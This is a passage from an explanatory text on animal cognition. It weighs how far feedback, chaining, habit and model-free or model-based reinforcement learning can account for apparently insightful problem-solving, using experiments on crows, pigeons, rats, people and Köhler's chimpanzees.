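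Taylor and two colleagues followed this up in 2012 with strings that lay flat, only one of which was connected to the food. The strings had slack in them, so the first pulls brought the food no closer. An animal that could simulate its pulls should pick the connected string from the start, whereas one that relies on feedback has to pull a string to find out what happens. People solved the problem, but no crow reliably preferred the connected string, and only one crow ever got any food. The Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012) reports the researchers' conclusion that crows solve the ordinary problem as they make the food move, not in their heads beforehand. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task* (2021) reports that these New Zealand parrots failed a similar test.

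These results are strong evidence that New Caledonian crows use feedback to pull up string, but much weaker evidence about what else the crows can do. *Animal Cognition* (2013), a commentary on the string experiments, asked whether they meant the end of research on insight in animals or called for a new approach. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) reported that the same species solved problems in which a bird uses one tool to get another and cannot see one stage from the next. Birds also drop stones into a tube of water to bring food within reach, and feedback from the rising food might keep them going there too. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* (2017) reports that children can manage without that feedback, but at that time nobody knew whether the birds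 could.

Feedback alone also doesn't explain why species differ. Probably any bird can learn from reward, yet adult greenfinches and canaries fail the ordinary string problem, and only 6% of goldfinches and 35% of siskins solved it within an hour. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows and parrots, which have larger forebrains, are quicker to connect what they do with what they see. If so, they could do better than other birds by learning faster, without planning.

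The explanation covers 84J's throwing better than his walking. If the shell cracks a little more with each throw, he has a reason to throw again. But carrying a coconut to the dock does nothing visible to the coconut, so feedback from the shell can't explain why he keeps walking.

### Chaining

Chaining can explain the walk. It links actions in a sequence in which the result of each step rewards that step and prompts the next. Suppose 84J once happened to pick up a coconut, carry it to the dock and throw it there, and that he has occasionally done the same since. Let V1, V2 and V3 be the values of picking up, carrying and throwing, where a higher value makes him readier to take that step. All three start at 0, and the meal at the end is worth 1. Each time he takes a step, its value moves halfway towards the value of whatever comes next:

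V1 ← V1 + 0.5 × (V2 − V1)

V2 ← V2 + 0.5 × (V3 − V2)

V3 ← V3 + 0.5 × (1 − V3)

The 0.5 is the learning rate, and he updates the values in the order he acts. On the first trial, carrying leads to throwing, which is still worth 0, so only throwing gains value. The values become (0, 0, 0.5). On the second trial, throwing is already worth 0.5, so carrying gains value too, and the values become (0, 0.25, 0.75). On the third, picking up also gains value, and they become (0.125, 0.5, 0.875). After the fifth trial, V1 is 0.5, and with further practice all three values approach 1.

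The value of the meal has moved back to the first step, although each update used only the value of the next step. The number 0.125 makes 84J slightly readier to pick up a coconut, but it contains no information about concrete, shells or food. This also removes the problem of delay that Thorndike's law of effect raised, because 84J reaches the dock as soon as he finishes carrying, and after enough trials reaching it is rewarding.

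Now suppose someone covers the dock with rubber after all the values have reached 1, so that throwing no longer produces a meal. The same rule gives (1, 1, 0.5) after one failure, (1, 0.75, 0.25) after two and (0.875, 0.5, 0.125) after three. So 84J should stay as ready as before to pick up coconuts until his third failure, when he will have almost no interest in throwing them.

Even if a monkey stopped as soon as he saw the rubber, this would not quite prove that he understood why the dock worked, because chained responses depend on how the situation looks and the rubber changes how the dock looks. The experimenter would also need to paint the bare concrete an unfamiliar colour. A monkey relying on a chain might hesitate at both surfaces, whereas one who knew that hardness mattered should hesitate only at the rubber, at least once he had felt that the painted dock was still hard.

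### Epstein's pigeons

The calculation explains how an animal learns a sequence it has already been through several times. Köhler's chimpanzees seemed to do something harder when they moved a box under a hanging banana, apparently without having practised the whole sequence. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) tested whether an animal could combine separately trained actions in this way for the first time. They chose pigeons because pigeons do not normally push things towards targets or climb on one object to reach another, so the researchers could control which of these skills each bird learned.

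They rewarded the birds with grain. In the full training, a bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which the researchers put in a different place each time. Separately, it learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The researchers also left it alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it. In the test, they hung the banana out of reach, put the box elsewhere in the chamber and took the green spot away. They had never rewarded a bird for pushing the box while the banana was present. They tested eleven birds in all:

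| What the birds had learned | Birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The full training | 4 | Three pushed the box to the banana, climbed and pecked within two minutes. The fourth did so after 24 minutes, once the researchers had dimmed the bright filming lights. |
| To push towards the spot, climb and peck, but not to stop jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes. |
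| To climb and peck, and to push the box but not towards anything | 2 | Pushed the box around aimlessly. One stopped in the right place after more than 14 minutes, climbed and pecked. |
| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box. |
| To peck the banana, but not to climb | 2 | Stretched towards the banana with the box already under it, then gave up. |

The birds solved the problem quickly, and their behaviour looked thoughtful. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Three Repertoires* (Epstein, 1985) reports times of 49, 67 and 101 seconds. Each bird first stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then it rather suddenly began to push the box, checking the banana's position and correcting its course as it went.

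Epstein and colleagues explained this moment by moment. At first the banana prompted one set of actions and the box another, and the competition between them looked like puzzlement. Stretching towards the banana soon faded because it had brought no reward when the banana was out of reach, so the bird turned to the box and pushed it. Once the box was under the banana, the bird had recreated the scene in which it had learned to climb and peck. In this last process, which they called automatic chaining, one action happens to create the situation that prompts the next. Unlike in the coconut example, no value has to travel back through the sequence.

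This explanation is weakest on why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, since they had learned to push it only towards a green spot. In a small pilot study, two birds that had learned to push towards the spot but had never pecked the banana did not push the box towards the banana. They did so after the researchers had rewarded them for pecking it. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the spot and the banana had become interchangeable as targets because both had led to food, a process they called functional generalisation. The psychologist Carmen Luciano later taught two pigeons to push a box away from a spot. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) reports that when she tested them with the banana, one pushed the box away from it and the other did not push at all. A bird that understood what the box was for would have had little reason to push it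 away from the banana.

Epstein also tested the idea that seeing a box under a banana makes the bird stop and climb. He taught one pigeon to push, to climb and to peck the banana as three separate actions, so that it had never seen the box beneath the banana. It reached the banana in about a minute, but much less elegantly. It pushed the box past the right place, nudged it back and forth for about 18 seconds before climbing, and then took almost ten more seconds to peck. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987), another pigeon also had to open a door to get at the box. It took nearly four minutes and kept pecking at the door after it was open. Each test used only one bird, but their disorderly solutions are what one would expect if each action depended on what the bird had in front of it at that moment.

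So a new and sudden solution is possible without instrumental reasoning, but the chimpanzees may have solved their problem differently. Köhler's animals had not been through weeks of carefully arranged rewards, and two animals can arrive at the same behaviour through different processes. The comparison between the groups of pigeons also proves less than it seems to, because even a bird that could reason would fail if it had not learned that boxes move and that it could stand on them. Shupe describes Epstein's lasting contribution as the worry that observers may be unable to tell an insightful solution from the product of association, though Shupe is rather more hopeful about this.

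### A box that cannot be stood on

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs objects that the animal has been rewarded for using in the same way but that differ in whether they would help. Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, did this with a second box. They first repeated Epstein's test. One pigeon solved it in 166 seconds. Another pushed the box around for the full 20 minutes, often close to the banana, but never climbed onto the box. They realised that they had never taught this bird to stop pushing when the target was absent. After they taught it this, it solved the problem in 128 seconds.

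They then taught two pigeons, one of them new, to push two blue boxes to a target. One box had a flat top. The other had a funnel sticking up from the middle and blunt metal pegs around the edge, so a pigeon could not comfortably stand on it. The birds had earned food equally for pushing either box. In the test, both boxes were the same distance from the banana. A pigeon that understood what the box was for should not have pushed the one with the funnel.

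Neither bird consistently favoured the useful box. The one that had already solved the single-box problem pushed both boxes around in two tests of about ten minutes each and never reached the banana. In the first test, it moved the useless box 138 cm and the useful one 108 cm. The new bird reached the banana in all three of its tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. It concentrated on the useful box in its first test, but in its second it moved the useless box much further, 302 cm against 183 cm. With only the useful, flat-topped box in the arena, the same bird reached the banana in 24 seconds.

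The new bird, at least, could tell the boxes apart, since it learned within a single session to push only the box with the funnel when only that earned food. But Cook and Fowler had taught the birds to stand on a red box, and neither had practised standing on the blue ones. Perhaps a pigeon can understand that it needs a box under the banana without noticing that a funnel would get in the way. Cook and Fowler reply that the need for such direct experience is part of their point, since the birds had handled both boxes for some time. The aimless pushing is harder to explain this way. With one box, 86% to 100% of pushes moved it closer to the banana. With two, about half of the pushes to the useful box did so in four of the five tests. A bird that knew it needed a box under the banana should have kept pushing towards the banana even if it had picked the wrong box.

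This is moderate evidence about pigeons, because the study used so few birds and a toy banana that was only indirectly connected with food. Cook and Fowler suggest also teaching pushing in one arena and standing in another that looks different. A reasoner should still be able to combine what it learned in each, but an animal that depends on familiar surroundings to prompt its actions should find this difficult.

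Rodrigues and colleagues found that pigeons playing a video game were similarly indifferent to whether a means was needed. The pigeons steered a figure around a touchscreen by pecking. They learned to guide it round barriers to a banana and, separately, to send it through portals to a green dot. Only three of the eight birds reached the tests. When a barrier cut the figure off from the banana and only a portal led past it, all three used the portal on their first attempt, with few wrong moves. But when the figure could reach the banana without a portal, one bird sent it through portals eleven times in about four and a half minutes. The other two avoided the portals on their first attempt at that puzzle but got stuck in them on their second. The birds had transferred what they had learned to a new target, but they seem to have been attracted to the portals whether or not using them helped.

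| Explanation | What triggers the act | What the animal represents | What would count against reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate routine | A particular kind of stimulus, such as an egg outside the nest | The object and where it is | It repeats the whole act however often someone removes the object partway through |
| Affordance | An opportunity in view | What it could do with the object now | It uses a tool that is ready but never prepares one for a use it cannot yet see |
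| Trial and error guided by feedback | An action that has just brought the goal visibly closer | Its last movement and the change it saw | It stops, or chooses at random, when the first steps have no visible effect |
| Chaining | The situation that the previous step produced | A value or response for each situation | It keeps taking the early steps after the last one stops working, or uses a useless object as readily as a useful one with the same history |

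## Does the agent act because it wants the outcome?

If 84J relies on a chain of stored values, he should keep carrying coconuts to the dock for a while after something has put him off coconut, because those values contain no information about food. A monkey who goes to the dock in order to eat should stop sooner. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria that draw on this kind of difference. An action must depend both on a belief that it causes a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion).

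The belief and the desire also have to make the action reasonable. A hungry man who remembers the sandwich in his bag may salivate. His hunger and his belief about the bag help cause this, but he doesn't salivate in order to get the sandwich. If he opens the bag, his belief and desire explain why doing so was sensible.

These demands are strict. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* by pointing out how readily people explain behaviour in mental terms, even that of a sunflower turning towards the light. They wanted scientists to be able to say when such an explanation is unacceptable.

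### Weakening the link between action and outcome

Experimenters test for the belief by contingency degradation, which means weakening the relation between an action and its outcome to see whether the animal acts less. If R is the action (the "response") and O is the outcome, a common measure of the relation is delta-P:

ΔP = P(O | R) − P(O | no R)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts, minus its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of a food pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that the rat also has a 10% chance of one in any second without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows presses as often as before, so under Thorndike's law of effect the rat should keep pressing. A rat that pressed because it believed that pressing produced pellets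 should stop, since it can now get just as many without pressing.

ΔP compares what happens with and without the action, whereas the difference-making inequality compares what happens when an intervention makes the action occur or prevents it. The two usually match here because the rat itself decides when to press. They would differ if the rat pressed only when a light was on and the light, not the press, caused the food to arrive.

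Blaisdell describes an experiment by Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1986) in which each rat could press a lever or pull a chain. One action earned sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. Once the rats were working steadily, the experimenters also gave them one of the foods without requiring either action. The rats did less of the action that earned that food and kept up the other. If the extra food had only kept them busy or made them less hungry, they should have cut back on both.

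The rats had therefore linked each action with its own food. It is less clear that they had noticed the change in ΔP, because a rat that has just had a lot of free sugar may be tired of sugar. An omission schedule avoids this problem by making ΔP negative, so the animal gets the food only if it does not act. The psychologist Peter Holland used one in 1979 with rats that heard a tone before food arrived. They lost the food if they went to the food tray during the tone, but they learned to go there anyway. Going to the tray was a Pavlovian response, which a signal for food triggers whether or not the response helps, even though it looks purposeful.

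The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal on an omission schedule might still be acting on a belief. Chicks in one experiment kept approaching a food bowl when moving away would have worked better, but they still got food about 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon. It had learned that a small visual stimulus meant food, and it pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out, so the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

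The timing makes it very unlikely that the pigeon pecked because it believed pecking produced food. It resumed pecking just after a run of trials in which it had got food by not pecking, when it had the least reason to hold that belief. We would expect this pattern if the stimulus itself attracted pecks whenever it signalled food.

### Making the reward unattractive

The test for desire is outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the reward less attractive and sees whether the animal works less for it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did something like the reverse in 1930. One group of their rats ran through a complicated maze for ten trials without finding any food and then found some at the end on the eleventh. On the next trial they made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. It seems they had learned the route and now had a reason to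 use it. But Blaisdell points out that a new reward might also quickly train a new response, without the animal expecting anything.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) avoided this problem by changing how much rats wanted the food without changing the food that the lever had produced. Nelson (2006) reports in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that the rats earned 50 sugar pellets at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. The experimenters then let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The rats came to refuse the pellets. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had not learned to associate the pellets with illness.

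During this test, the lever produced nothing. This is essential, because a rat that got a pellet would taste something disgusting just after pressing, and under the law of effect that alone would weaken the pressing. The rat would then be learning to stop through a new series of failures. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that the lever gives pellets, and that pellets now taste disgusting.

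Nausea might also have made the rats less willing to do anything. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) ruled this out by training rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. When they paired one food with illness, the rats mostly gave up the action that had earned it and kept performing the other. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) got a similar result without making the rats ill. They let rats eat their fill of one food for an hour, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had earned it.

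However, a rat could pass this test without believing that its action does anything. If it has come to associate the lever with sugar, it may avoid the lever once sugar disgusts it. Likewise, if someone put 84J off coconut, he might refuse to touch coconuts at all, whatever he knew about the dock. *Actions and Habits* (2018) therefore also requires that the effect of devaluation depend on the relation between action and outcome. One could test this with a single rod that a rat pushes left for sugar and right for pellets. Both actions involve the same rod, so disgust at the rod could not explain why the rat gave up only one of them.

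Failing the test can mislead as well. In Heyes and Dickinson's example, rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry don't change how hard they work when made thirsty, unless they have previously had both the solution and dry pellets while thirsty. They have to learn from experience how good each is in that state. An experimenter who didn't know this might expect thirsty rats to want the solution more than the pellets, find no change in how hard they work, and wrongly conclude that they don't act on desires. Similarly, Blaisdell says that rats usually have to taste a devalued food again before they work less for it, and attributes some early failures to experimenters who did not allow for this.

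Allen and Bekoff took this worry further, suggesting that an action could fail both tests and still come from an intentional state, such as a predator's mental image of its prey. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that this was possible but asked how anyone could tell. Evolution has made most animals behave sensibly in their normal surroundings, with or without beliefs, so the evidence has to come from situations in which the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds. This seems right as a rule about evidence, but it gives no reason to conclude that every animal that fails the tests lacks beliefs and desires, and Heyes and Dickinson didn't claim that it does.

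### When practice turns an action into a habit

In Adams's first experiment, published in 1980, rats had five days of training in pressing a lever for pellets, mostly with rewards that became available about once a minute. Making them averse to the pellets did not reduce their pressing in the test without reward. They did press less once the lever produced pellets again, so the aversion was real, but they hadn't used it to decide whether to press during the test without reward.

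In 1982 Adams compared different amounts of training directly. He made half the rats in each group averse to the pellets and then tested them without reward:

| How the rats were trained | Rewards earned by pressing | Did averse rats press less without reward? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for every press | 100 | Yes |
| A reward for every press | 500 | No |
| 50 rewards at one per press, then 50 at one per nine presses on average, over 2 days | 100 | Yes |
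| The same, over 10 days | 100 | No |
| 50 rewards at one per press, then one session at one per ten presses on average | 100 | Yes |
| 50 rewards at one per press, then nine sessions at one per ten presses on average | 500 | No |
| 50 rewards at one per press, then nine sessions of free pellets without a lever, then 500 presses at one reward per ten on average | 100 | No |

The rats that earned 500 rewards had formed a habit in the technical sense, a response triggered by the situation regardless of the outcome's current value. Missing tastes of the pellet can't explain why they differed from the 100-reward group, since Adams treated both groups the same way. But the results don't all fit the idea that repeating an action makes it automatic. The rats in the third row pressed about 500 times in two days and still took account of the pellets' value. The rats in the last row earned only 100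 rewards but did not take account of it, so eating many free pellets seems to have been enough to change how they behaved.

The schedule of rewards also matters. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) trained some rats on a ratio schedule, where a certain number of presses earns a reward, and others on an interval schedule, where a press earns a reward only after some time has passed. They matched the groups for either how often a press produced a reward or how far apart the rewards came. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed less but the interval rats did not. Pressing twice as fast produces food twice as often on a ratio schedule, but almost no extra food on an interval schedule.

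*Actions and Habits* uses this difference to connect the two criteria. In its theory, a rat's belief that pressing causes food depends on how closely its rates of pressing and eating have risen and fallen together. Goal-directed and habitual control operate at the same time, and their effects add. A rat that has settled into fast, steady pressing rarely finds out what happens when it stops, so it experiences little correlation between pressing and eating, and habit accounts for more of its behavior. This would also explain why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. They had several actions to choose from, so they kept having periods in which they did not perform a given action.

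Other results fit the idea that long training weakens the role of the belief. Dickinson, Squire and colleagues (1998) gave rats two levers that both earned pellets. They then delivered sugar solution about every 30 seconds but postponed it whenever a rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned not to press the one that postponed the sugar, but rats that had earned 360 on each pressed both as before.

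Long training probably doesn't erase a rat's belief about which food the lever produces. When Coutureau and Killcross (2003) temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex, a part of the frontal lobe, in rats with long training, the rats again took account of what the food was worth. They must still have had the belief to do so. An animal can therefore fail the devaluation test while having the knowledge it would need to pass.

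### Have people been any easier to train into habits?

Experimenters have found it hard to produce habits in people by repetition. Until 2018, only one published experiment had done so. In that experiment, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) taught 31 people to press keys for two different snacks, 16 of them over one day and 15 over three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of training were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

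De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that failed to show that longer training produces habits. In one, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their left or right wrist. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes in front of the participants and told them that wrist would receive no more shocks. Someone acting out of habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist. The group with more training showed no stronger habits. The result was the same in a version that used loud noises, in a computer task with rewards, and in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

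The shock experiment is a weaker comparison with rats because people had only 33 trials of practice and, having just been told about an electrode, had a very simple instruction to follow. These limits do not explain the two failed replications, which used the same task as the original success and had at least 24 people in each group. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly in devaluation tests, which researchers have taken as a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues suggest that these patients may instead be worse at acting on their goals.

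*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had more success inducing habits with a game that people played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who practiced the most and earned the most rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone creates habits.

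The tests may be partly at fault. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on a test in which responding prevents the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who has eaten half a bag of crisps and presses a key for more may be responding automatically, or may still want more. An experimenter therefore needs to check that the devaluation worked before calling the response a habit.

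### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning researchers, who study how people, animals and machines learn from reward, draw a similar distinction in computational terms. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how rewarding each outcome is for it, then uses these to calculate the actions' values when it has to choose.

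Suppose pressing a lever gives sugar water, worth 10 to a rat, and pulling a chain gives pellets, worth 6. After long training, both kinds of learner value the lever at 10 and the chain at 6, and both press the lever. Then the rat drinks sugar water somewhere else and is ill, so that sugar water is now worth 0 to it:

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free: stored value | 10 | 6 | Lever |
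| Model-based: computed value | 0 | 6 | Chain |

The stored value stays at 10 because a model-free learner updates an action's value only from what follows that action, and the rat hasn't pressed the lever since it became ill. The model-based learner looks up the lever's outcome, sugar water, and computes a value of 0.

The test has to be run without reward, because a model-free rat that received the devalued sugar water could switch to the chain without looking ahead. Suppose the lever's stored value moves halfway towards whatever the rat gets, as in the coconut example. If one press delivers the now worthless sugar water, the lever's value falls from 10 to 5, below the chain's 6, and the model-free rat switches. If the press delivers nothing, the value also falls to 5, but this happens whether or not the model-free rat has an aversion to sugar water. Comparing averse and non-averse rats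 without reward therefore isolates the effect of the outcome's value.

Dayan and Berridge (2014) note that researchers commonly treat model-based control as the mechanism of goal-directed action and model-free control as the mechanism of habit, though they add that there are intermediate forms. These pairings may not hold closely in people. In an exploratory analysis, *A novel free-operant framework* found that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour in the phone game, and that model-based learning was associated with neither goal-directed behaviour nor habit.

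### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one main result per animal, since the experimenter can spoil a food only so many times. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task with hundreds of choices, meant to separate the two kinds of control. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes it, a person first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one. On either screen, the person makes a second choice, which may earn money.

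*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a task in which each first choice leads to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so people have to keep learning which screen is better.

The revealing trials are the ones with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses left, unexpectedly lands on yellow, and wins. A simple model-free learner raises the value of left, since left came before the win, and chooses left again. A model-based learner raises the value of yellow. Say both screens had seemed to offer a 50% chance of winning, and yellow now seems to offer 60%. The values of the first choices are then:

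Left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Right: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

So the model-based learner switches to right after winning on left. The two learners should tend to choose as follows:

| What happened after the last first choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| Rare screen, win | Repeats it | Switches |
| Usual screen, no win | Switches | Switches |
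| Rare screen, no win | Switches | Repeats it |

People generally show a mixture of these patterns. But a model-free pattern is weak evidence that someone cannot plan, because simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning does not improve performance in the original task. When the difference is as small as that between 0.53 and 0.57, someone might reasonably decide that planning isn't worth the effort.

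### How to look like a planner without planning

Model-free strategies can also produce choices that look model-based under certain conditions, as Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed by simulation in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* This can happen when the learner has a more detailed description of its situation. The simple model-free learner treats every first choice as the same situation. Another learner might distinguish trials on which the last win came on yellow from trials on which it came on green, and store separate values for left and right in each case.

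Because the chances of winning change slowly, a recent win on yellow is a sign that yellow is still the better screen. Suppose that after such a win, yellow wins 60% of the time on average and green 40%. Choosing right then wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time, and choosing left wins 46%. A learner that only tracks its winnings will come to value right at about 0.54 and left at about 0.46 after a win on yellow. It will then choose right whenever it wins on yellow, even if it got there by a rare transition from left. A planner does the same, but this learner chooses right out of habit, without ever having stored the fact that right leads to yellow.

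Experimenters can make the habit ineffective by changing which screen each choice usually leads to. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that occasionally reverses these links. After a reversal, right usually leads to green, so choosing right after a win on yellow wins only 46% of the time. If both arrangements are equally common, the habit wins 50% of the time in the long run, no better than guessing. A planner can still do well by tracking which arrangement currently applies.

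*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version of the task with an explicit cue when the transitions reverse. The cue makes the task easier for a planner, but it may also help the imitator. A learner that tracked the cue would have four situations to distinguish instead of two, and with enough practice it could store the right choice for each. A better test would use an arrangement the learner has never met and allow too few trials for it to learn new values from wins and losses.

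A learner can also store predictions of where its actions will take it, without working through the steps each time. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a scheme of this kind, the successor representation, in 1993. For each action the learner stores N, the number of times it expects to reach each later state. It keeps a separate record of r, the present reward in that state. In a short task where delay doesn't matter, the value of an action is the sum over all later states s:

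V(action) = Σ N(action, s) × r(s)

In a hypothetical maze, the left door leads through a white hall to sugar water and the right door leads through a black hall to pellets. For the left door, the rat has stored a prediction of one visit to the white hall and one to the sugar water. With sugar water worth 10 and pellets worth 6, it goes left. If the experimenter makes sugar water worthless, the left door's value drops to 0 at once and the rat goes right, so it passes the devaluation test. It would also produce the model-based pattern in the two-step task, because its stored predictions would be 0.7 and 0.3 and it would compute the same sum as the planner.

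Now suppose that sugar water is still good, but the experimenter swaps the ends of the halls, so that the white hall leads to pellets and the black hall to sugar water. The experimenter puts the rat directly into each hall, so it can learn this without going through either door. A planner can combine what it learns with what it knows about the doors, and it should go right. The rat with a successor representation still predicts that the left door leads to sugar water, so it goes left. Its stored prediction includes the hall and the water, but not that it reaches the water through the hall. It will correct the prediction only after going through the doors again.

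This rat responds immediately to a change in what it wants and represents what its action leads to, so it would be unfair to call its choice a habit. It may well satisfy both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. But it cannot infer from a change in an intermediate step that its action now has a different result. The devaluation test cannot reveal this limitation, because it changes the value of the goal but not the steps that lead to it.

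### Knowing what an action gets you

Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned which food the lever gave, and they pressed it less when they no longer wanted that food. This is much better evidence against a bare stimulus-response link than Thorndike's escape times, because a cat could get faster with practice whether it had only such a link or wanted the fish outside. But the rats had already earned 100 rewards before the test, so the result doesn't show whether a rat could have worked out that the lever would produce food before it had ever pressed it.

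An agent can reason instrumentally without discovering the means for itself, as the colleague with the paper clip showed. The more serious gap is that a rat can pass the test without representing any intermediate state M. It needs to know only that pellets come when it presses the lever. That knowledge can be entirely egocentric, since the rat needn't understand that the lever's downward movement releases the pellet, or that a pellet would also come if a falling object pushed the lever down.

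If 84J stopped taking coconuts to the dock as soon as he lost his taste for coconut, and we could rule out disgust at the shell as the reason, we would know that he goes there for the food. But he might still know only that carrying a coconut to that place and throwing it gets him something to eat. To find out whether he knows that the concrete cracks the shell, someone would have to lay a new slab in a part of the island where he has never opened anything, let him feel how hard it is, and watch where he takes the next coconut.

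## Is a sudden solution evidence of insight?

If 84J felt the new slab, paused, and then carried his next coconut straight to it, many observers would say he had an insight. Wolfgang Köhler relied on this kind of evidence when he studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1917. In *The Mentality of Apes*, Köhler (1925) objected that Thorndike's cats usually could not see how the parts of a puzzle box were connected, and so had little chance to use any intelligence they had. In his own tests, he blocked the direct way to some food, left a roundabout way open, and generally kept everything relevant in view.

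He also noticed that the cats in Thorndike's experiments that got out by licking themselves gradually reduced the lick to a trace of one. If the door then stayed shut, they did not lick again at once, whereas a cat that had pressed a thumb-piece without success would press it again. So even Thorndike's cats may have treated a mechanism differently from an act that had no visible connection with the door.

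### Boxes and sticks

In January 1914, Köhler shut six young chimpanzees in a room with a banana nailed to the roof, out of reach, and a wooden box about two and a half metres from it. All six jumped for the fruit. One of them, Sultan, soon gave up and paced about. Suddenly he stopped in front of the box, tipped it over towards the banana, climbed on while it was still half a metre short, and jumped. He took his first bite about five minutes after the test began, but only a few seconds after he stopped at the box. The next day Köhler put the box five metres away, and Sultan fetched it as soon as he took in the situation.

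Koko, who was about three, solved the problem much less directly. Köhler gave him a small box as a toy, and about an hour later tied him up near a wall where fruit was hanging, with the box a few metres away. Koko jumped, tried to lasso the fruit with his rope, and turned away. Then he began returning to the box and pushing it slightly while he looked at the fruit. After Köhler added a piece of orange to the fruit, Koko dragged the box at least three metres, climbed onto it and tore the fruit down. The test took just under a quarter of an hour.

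A few minutes later Köhler hung the fruit more than three metres further along the wall. Koko dragged the box towards it but stopped a quarter of a metre short, looked confused, and began knocking the box about. In the tests that followed he stared at the box, sat on it and attacked it, but did not use it. He did not drag it under the fruit again until 19 days after his first success, and from then on he kept the solution.

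By Thorndike's standard, Koko's first success did not show understanding, because an animal that understood the solution should repeat it next time. That standard seems a little harsh, since people also have good ideas and then forget them. But anyone who had watched only the first test would have thought Koko understood boxes much better than he did.

Sultan's most famous solution was partly an accident. Köhler gave him two hollow bamboo rods, one thin enough to fit inside the other, and put fruit outside the bars where neither rod could reach it. Sultan failed for more than an hour. At one point he used one rod to push the other along the ground until it touched the fruit. Köhler called this a "good error" because it made contact with the fruit, though it could not bring it closer. Köhler then put his finger into the opening of one rod as a hint, but this didn't help. He ended the test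 and left Sultan with the rods.

According to the keeper, Sultan sat playing with the two rods and happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thin one a little way into the thick one, jumped up, ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana. This happened within five minutes of the end of the test. When the rods came apart, he joined them again and went on pulling in fruit without stopping to eat it.

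Köhler cared about how Sultan used the accident, since scientists also make discoveries by accident and then follow them up intelligently. Sultan's later behaviour is good evidence for this view. When Köhler gave him a wide tube that was closed at both ends, Sultan picked it up to join it to a thinner one, stopped, looked at its other end, and dropped both. He responded to information about the means without first failing repeatedly. An affordance could explain that, since the chimpanzees constantly poked sticks into holes and this tube had none. It is less clear that an affordance could explain what he did when Köhler plugged the opening with a block of wood. Sultan tried to squeeze the thin tube in beside the block, failed, pulled the block out, threw it away and joined the tubes.

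### Köhler's criterion

Köhler thought that an observer could usually see the difference between a real solution and a lucky one. He watched hens trying to reach food on the other side of a wire fence. They rushed back and forth in front of it, and if this happened to bring a hen to a spot where the way round was short, she ran the rest in a single curve. A 15-month-old girl in a similar position pushed against the barrier, looked slowly along it, laughed, and trotted round it without stopping.

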